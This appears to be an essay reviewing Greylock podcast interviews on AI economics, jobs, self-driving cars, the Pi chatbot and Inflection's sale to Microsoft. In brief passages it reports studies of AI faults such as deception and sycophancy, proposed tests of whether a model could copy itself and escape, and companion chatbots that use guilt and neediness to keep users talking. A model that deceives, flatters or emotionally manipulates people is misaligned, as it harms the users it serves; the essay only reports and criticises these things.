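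Two studies from August 2026 tested different parts of the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault had a measurement, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again.

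In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton showed each model 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% or more about one time in thirty. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

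So Altman was right that AI would help, at least with faults that researchers already know how to measure. For the plan to work, people still have to choose which problems to work on and recognise bad solutions that score well, and AI agents can now produce proposals much faster than people can read them.

In January 2023 Altman told Loizos that the bad outcome from AI was "lights out for all of us", which became one of his most quoted remarks. He had given a similar warning at the summit, where he described the world as on a precipice between a great outcome and a terrible one, though he thought it unproductive to act out of fear. He told Loizos that his main short-term worry was accidental misuse, and that it was impossible to overstate the importance of alignment work. But he also called work on alignment and work on capabilities "almost the same thing", since progress on one had helped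 the other. That was true of InstructGPT, but it is a convenient belief for a company that sells capabilities, and the results on *TASTE* count against it, because newer models did no better at judging safety research.

### Cheap intelligence and a basic income

Altman said at the summit that the costs of intelligence and energy were both heading towards zero. He is partly right about intelligence. In early 2025 he said the price of "a given level of AI" was falling about tenfold every 12 months, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely*. At that rate, something that cost $1,000 would cost ten cents four years later. He also conceded that pushing the frontier forward would not get cheaper. People use more AI as it becomes cheaper, so total spending has risen sharply. In September 2025, at OpenAI's 800-acre data centre site in Texas, Altman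 said that everything the company was building would still not meet the demand for ChatGPT, Fortune reported.

Electricity prices for American households rose from about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2022 to more than 16 cents in 2024, though Altman had hoped energy would become cheaper. His hopes rested largely on fusion, and he was chairman of Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million.

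If machines do most of the work, their owners may receive most of the income. In an essay he discussed at GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman had already proposed taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult. At the summit he pointed to a large experiment with a basic income, a regular payment without conditions. OpenResearch, a nonprofit separate from OpenAI, ran the experiment. Altman helped raise $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own, according to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*.

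The researchers recruited 3,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois, who earned an average of just under $30,000 a year. From November 2020 to October 2023, a randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison, according to TubeGraph. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported that people who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. In a companion study, stress fell and access to food improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

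Both opponents and supporters of basic income can cite these results, because recipients worked less but still kept nearly seven-eighths of the extra money. The results provide little evidence about a world of very capable AI, because the participants lived in an ordinary economy where their labour was still worth something, and they knew the payments would stop after three years. By 2026 Altman had turned from basic income towards shared ownership. He said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need" as income shifts from workers to owners.

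### Cognitive work and engineers' jobs

Kevin Scott thought people had overestimated what AI would do in factories and underestimated its effect on cognitive work. He said that any repetitive mental task, however sophisticated, was within reach, and named marking up contracts, diagnosing illness and programming. Copilot was already producing more than 40% of its users' code, and he said the hardest part of building it had been the layer that screens requests and answers for security flaws, bias and copyrighted text. Scott had a commercial interest in Copilot, but his forecast was a good one. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, Infobae, October 2026). Scott did not expect AI to do all of a lawyer's or programmer's job, and so far engineers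 have moved towards directing and reviewing the work.

Hoffman was firmer about employment. He said that if AI doubled what an engineer could produce, "you're not going to shrink any engineering jobs whatsoever", because the world wants far more software than it has. He thought the same was true of writing and design. That December, he told a Fortune conference that workers in fields from software to medicine could expect to benefit within five years (Koterbski, 2022).

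The claim depends on demand, because if each engineer produces twice as much, customers must buy at least twice as much software to keep the number of jobs steady. Hoffman's example from design is less comforting. He imagined an illustrator who once charged a small business $500 for a logo and could now charge $50 by using the image generator DALL-E. She would need ten times as many customers to earn the same income, and some of them could use DALL-E to make their own logos.

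The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total headcount had not clearly dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

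These studies cover many occupations, so they can't settle a claim about engineers alone, but they do suggest that Hoffman's question was too broad. Total employment in a profession can hold steady while firms stop hiring beginners, and "amplification", his word for AI that extends what people can do, is most helpful to people who already have jobs.

### Accepting imperfect cars

Hoffman complained in the opening episode that people wanted self-driving cars to be perfectly safe. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, he said, so society should accept cars that still kill 3,000 or 5,000. He then spoke of a car eight times safer than a human driver, which would save seven lives for every person who died. That matches his higher figure, since an eighth of 40,000 is 5,000 deaths, or 35,000 fewer than now.

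He was less careful about how to get there. He suggested that self-driving cars need only match the typical driver, because the worst 10% cause a huge share of the deaths. If they cause half, the other 90% cause 20,000 deaths a year, and about 22,000 people would still die each year if everyone drove as they do. That would be a great improvement, but getting down to 5,000 would require cars that drive far better than ordinary people.

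The robotaxis of one company, Waymo, may do so. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, which makes them between six and seven times safer by that measure. Most of the researchers were Waymo employees. The evidence on deaths alone was much thinner. American drivers kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance studied.

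Hoffman also said that the self-driving technology of 2022 would already save "tons of lives", naming Aurora and Nuro. Greylock had invested in both, and he offered no crash data for either. A year later, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. The public can reasonably accept an imperfect self-driving car if it is safer than the alternative, but needs honest crash reporting from the maker to know whether it is.

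### Decisions that nobody can explain

Motamedi was more cautious than his partner. He said that much real-world use of AI was "rightfully blocked" because the industry could not yet explain and audit its models' decisions. His example was a bank whose model rejects a loan application. American law forbids lenders to reject people for reasons such as race, and requires them to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. The bank can't show that it obeyed the law unless it can say which facts led to the rejection.

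He wanted the industry to agree on what counts as an explanation, how to audit decisions and which standards of fairness to apply to the results. Fairness is probably the hardest of these, given the 21 competing definitions Manyika had mentioned. Greylock also had a financial interest here through its stake in TruEra, which sold tools for explaining and auditing models. But he said in public that some of his industry's products should wait, which few investors do.

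Researchers still can't fully explain large models. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to give a complete account of what happens inside them and had turned to more limited tools. The obstacle Motamedi described exists in lending because a law requires lenders to give reasons. No such law applied to general chatbots, and companies released them, including ChatGPT, without anyone being able to explain their answers.

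## Interviews from 2023 on: GPT-4, personal AI and a change of subject

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. From then on, Hoffman and his guests were discussing products many listeners had already tried. Greylock's *Sam Altman & Reid Hoffman* (2023), a 39-minute episode also titled "AI Field Notes", came out on 3 April. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board the month before and had just published *Impromptu*, a book he wrote with GPT-4, which he could use before its public release.

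### GPT-4 as an amplifier

Hoffman said GPT-4 had made the book perhaps twice as easy to write and ten times as fast, mainly by solving the "blank page problem". He would ask it how AI could help education and what critics would say, and within two minutes he had both answers to argue with. It also made things up. When Hoffman asked whether he had ever made a version of the board game Settlers of Catan, GPT-4 correctly said he had, but named it as Secret Hitler, a game other people designed. He spotted the mistake because he already knew the answer, but most people asking a question don't.

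Altman was often more cautious than Hoffman. When Hoffman suggested that teachers could cut 60 hours of grading to three, Altman said there were "probably some concerns" about using the model for that. He thought it would "rightfully" be a long time before most people wanted a fully automated doctor, and he preferred tools that helped human doctors.

Altman said nobody knew how AI would affect jobs in the very long term. In the short term he expected people to produce more, because the world wanted much more than it was getting. He added that dividing work between people wastes so much effort on communication that one person made twice as productive might do the work of three and a half or four. Altman meant this as good news, but it makes Hoffman's 2022 promise about engineering jobs harder to keep. If Altman was right, customers would have to buy three or four times as much software, rather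 than twice as much, to keep everyone employed.

Altman also said, "my belief is we need at least one more really big idea", and thought somebody would very probably discover it within three to five years. OpenAI may have found one sooner with o1, a model released in September 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Other laboratories soon copied the approach. But Altman had not said what the idea would need to achieve, so he could count almost any large advance as a success.

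### Feedback, alignment and licences

Greylock's description of the episode says that Hoffman's account of using GPT-4 was exactly the kind of data OpenAI needed to develop the technology safely. In the conversation, Altman said only that feedback was "very helpful as we think about future versions", because people found new uses and "new places where it breaks". But such feedback misses some harms, because people won't report getting help with a crime and can't report false answers they believed.

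Altman said OpenAI had made progress on alignment, but that people "probably aren't even close to knowing how to align a super intelligence". He said RLHF was useful for current models, but that it would be "a very grave mistake" to think it had solved the problem. Hoffman approved of the answer and took it as a sign of proper attention to safety. Altman then clarified that OpenAI knew how to make GPT-4 "safe in the ways we know about so far". Hoffman said people should "take heart" from this and turned to the best case. He did not ask why OpenAI was working towards superintelligence when it couldn't yet align one, or what would make it stop.

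Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee six weeks later, on 16 May, Altman made proposals that had not come up on the podcast. He wanted a federal agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

The proposal follows from what Altman told Hoffman, because a developer that knows only some of its model's dangers is a poor judge of whether to release it. It would also have suited OpenAI commercially, since a large company can afford a licensing process more easily than a new rival can. Altman tried to address this objection by asking senators to exempt small companies and open-source projects below the threshold. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release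 would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Greylock's partners had faced the same question in early 2023 at a Morgan Stanley conference, in a session the firm released as *AI's Transformative Power*. The banker Umi Mehta raised the idea of a government agency to regulate what came out of ChatGPT. Motamedi replied that companies would adapt models to each customer's private data and build tools to explain their output. Hoffman added "regulatory logging and all this stuff that's a hassle in your life". Both answers dealt with the concerns of a bank deciding whether to buy the product, and neither addressed harm to members of the public from someone else's use of it.

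### Pi and its safeguards

Greylock released *The AI Friend Zone* on 10 May 2023, a week after Inflection launched its chatbot Pi, short for "personal intelligence". Heather Mack, Greylock's head of editorial, interviewed Hoffman and Suleyman as founders of Inflection. All three worked for Greylock, which had incubated Inflection and so had money in the product.

Suleyman said most AI so far had been about IQ and finding information, while Pi was for conversation. It would remember earlier conversations, ask questions and help people prepare for a hard talk with a boss or friend. He expected that everyone would eventually have a personal AI that could negotiate with an airline's AI over a delayed flight. Hoffman insisted that Pi would help people with their relationships and would not replace them.

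The first safeguard was training Pi with a form of RLHF. People wrote some of the example responses and other versions of the AI produced the rest. Pi learned from tens of thousands, or in some cases millions, of comparisons between them.

Suleyman gave more detail a year later, according to *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, a machine transcript of another Greylock interview. Inflection called its paid raters "AI teachers". They had degrees, mostly spoke English as their first language, and had to pass 20 hours of training and tests. For each task, they read two ten-turn conversations and decided which proposed answer better fitted a long, detailed policy. Suleyman also made his own staff take the test, and said that most people failed.

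This is careful work, but ten turns are too few to show whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot. Six months of replies that are each kind and sensible can still help a lonely person stay at home.

The second safeguard was that Pi refused to play a romantic partner. Suleyman said Pi would push back politely but firmly when a conversation headed that way, so that "you get friend zoned pretty quickly". An outsider can test this rule in a few minutes. Suleyman kept to it after leaving Inflection, saying in October 2025, when he was at Microsoft, that the company would not build chatbots for erotica. But people can also become attached to a friend, and he had described Pi as an "ever-present relationship".

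The third was a promise about how Inflection would make money. Mack asked what Hoffman had learned from social media, whose founders had underestimated the harm it could do. Hoffman answered that a company should design its business to gain when its users do. LinkedIn had tried to save people time, he said, and "if a person only uses Pi for five minutes, that's great". Suleyman wanted to charge in a way that gave Inflection no reason to keep people engaged for as long as possible.

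They did not say what that way of charging would be, and Pi was free. In March 2024 Inflection reported as a success that the average conversation with Pi lasted 33 minutes and that one in ten lasted over an hour. That June Suleyman recommended voice to startup founders, partly because people who talked to Pi aloud had the longest conversations and were the most likely to come back. These statements suggest that the company was judging itself by the measure its founders had warned against. They don't prove that Inflection designed Pi to hold people's attention, since people also have long conversations with a good listener.

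Suleyman also made a mistake about model size when he said developers could now match "GPT-4, 175 billion parameters" with models 15 or 20 times smaller. Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, and 175 billion is the figure for GPT-3, released in 2020. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4. The claim is reasonable for GPT-3. A model 15 to 20 times smaller would have 9 to 12 billion parameters, and in February 2023 Meta had reported that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests. No model of that size came close to GPT-4 in May 2023.

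### The public benefit corporation

To protect these aims, the founders made Inflection a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI's business took in 2025. Hoffman said this would let the directors base decisions on a mission of healthy, beneficial AI as well as on shareholders' interests. Suleyman called the structure experimental and said "it doesn't solve all the problems".

In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, so a Pi user who thought the company had betrayed its mission could not take it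 to court. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders.

The structure therefore makes it harder for investors to sue directors who give up profit for the mission, but it does much less to restrain directors who don't want to put the mission first.

### Who gains

Mack then told her own firm's partners that many of the people building AI had already done well from earlier waves of technology and might do very well from this one too, and asked whether that was accurate.

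Hoffman said the most important thing was to spread the benefits widely. He pointed out that Suleyman came from a working-class background, and that Greylock worked with women and with founders from communities of colour. Suleyman cited consumer electronics, saying that a billionaire and someone earning $20,000 a year use phones of the same quality. He expected access to intelligence, kindness and emotional support to become just as equal. A child without a supportive family could then have encouragement and the best tutor in the world.

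Suleyman's argument about access is serious, and free chatbots have largely confirmed it, but Mack had asked who would profit. Nearly everyone can buy a good phone, and those sales made Apple's shareholders rich. Hoffman came closer to answering Mack's question by talking about who gets to found companies, though the same investors can still get most of the returns from a more varied group of founders.

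In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection co-founders Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of the company's 70 employees. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported for The Information that Microsoft would pay about $650 million, mostly for a licence to offer Inflection's models on its cloud service. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, roughly $30 million was for Inflection to waive its legal rights over the hiring.

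Hu and Varghese reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, that Greylock and some other investors would receive 1.5 times what they had put in. The technology writer Siegler quotes a fuller breakdown from The Information, in which investors in the first round, of $225 million, got 1.5 times their money and those in the later $1.3 billion round got 1.1 times. Paying everyone on those terms would cost almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft's fee, so Inflection would have had to return much of the cash it had raised and not yet spent. Greylock's gain was about 22% a year over two years, which is respectable but well short of what venture investors hope for from a company valued at $4 billion.

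Pi's users did less well. Fortune (2024) reported that Inflection turned away from the consumer version of Pi less than a year after its launch. The article also raised the question of Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board. Hoffman had co-founded and invested in Inflection, which was losing its staff. He was also a partner at Greylock, which the deal repaid, and a director of Microsoft, the buyer.

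Inflection's benefit status did not prevent any of this, because its duties applied to directors, while employees were free to resign and Microsoft was free to hire them. The directors could also have defended the deal as consistent with the mission, since a company can't protect its users for long without an income, and Suleyman said that week that Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to Daily Maverick (2024). Britain's competition regulator cleared the arrangement in September 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) treated it as a merger but found no realistic prospect that it would substantially reduce competition, and the regulator had no reason to consider what would happen to Pi's safeguards.

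### Companion chatbots since Pi

Later research supports the founders' worry about rewarding engagement. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how six popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. About two in five replies used guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after the goodbye by as much as 14-fold. One of the six, a wellness app, did not use these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

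The evidence on loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues had earlier found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness for a while, about as much as talking to another person. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

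Lawmakers have acted mainly on the dangers that are easiest to describe. Since November 2025 New York has required companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law in force since January 2026 has similar rules. It also requires chatbots to remind users known to be children to take breaks, and lets people who are harmed sue. Legislators removed a provision in an early draft that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use. That provision was the closest to Suleyman's complaint about social media and would have affected the companies' income most directly.

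In June 2024, Greylock promoted a very different idea of companionship when it released an interview with Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika. Greylock described Replika's chatbot as designed for people to spend time with rather than to save them time.

### Suleyman's test for intelligence

The Kuyda interview was part of Greylock's *Product-Led AI*, a series that partner Seth Rosenberg started in spring 2024 to ask how companies make AI useful. Greymatter carried several of its episodes, including one with Suleyman on 20 June. By then he ran Microsoft's consumer AI and was still a venture partner at Greylock. Rosenberg didn't ask him about the Inflection deal, made three months earlier.

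Suleyman began with the definition of intelligence that had inspired DeepMind. His co-founder Shane Legg had defined it as the ability to perform well across a wide range of environments. Suleyman thought this put too much emphasis on generality, which is hard to measure. The Turing test, in which a machine passes if people mistake it for a human in conversation, was easier to apply, but chatbots had nearly passed it and it was still unclear whether they were intelligent. He preferred to measure what a system can do. In his "modern Turing test", an AI gets a broad goal, such as creating a new product. It has the product designed, made and marketed, and tries to earn perhaps a million dollars. He expected a system to manage this before 2030.

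Profit is easier to measure than the criteria in most definitions of AGI, but it also depends on luck, and a system could pass by cheating its customers. The test is also in tension with his views on safety. In the same interview, he said that an AI able to set its own goals, make its own plans and acquire its own resources would be dangerous and that governments should regulate it. A system that passed his test would already do the last two. He wanted developers to build "narrow" autonomy instead, with a specific goal and few permitted actions.

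He explained well why agents were difficult. Booking a restaurant takes about six steps, such as checking two calendars and entering card details, and a model has to do each one correctly and in the right order. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all six only 26% of the time. At 99% a step, it succeeds 94% of the time. A model can write a good poem long before it can reliably book a table, because a poem has no single correct version.

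Suleyman thought reliable agents would need about a hundred times more computing power in training and would arrive in roughly two years. His timing was close, since personal agents reached a mass market in 2026. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg (2025) that people would very probably be able to buy their next Christmas presents through an AI agent, and during 2026 OpenAI released agents that could do this. He was less accurate in predicting that specialised systems would come well before one that could move between marketing, medicine and law. By 2026 companies were using the same general models for all sorts of work.

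### The podcast after June 2024

That was the last interview on Greymatter with the head of a major company's AI work. According to Greylock's episode list, an episode on identity security followed in July 2024 and one on billing software in October. The next episode, on 24 June 2025, introduced *The Intelligent Marketer*, a new podcast about AI in marketing and commerce. In August 2026, that episode was still the newest of Greymatter's 311. After July 2024, *Product-Led AI* released only one more episode, in November 2025, about customer relationship management software.

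Interviews with AI leaders continued on other shows, including Hoffman's podcast *Possible*, which he had announced at the Morgan Stanley conference. Suleyman, for example, was the guest on Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*
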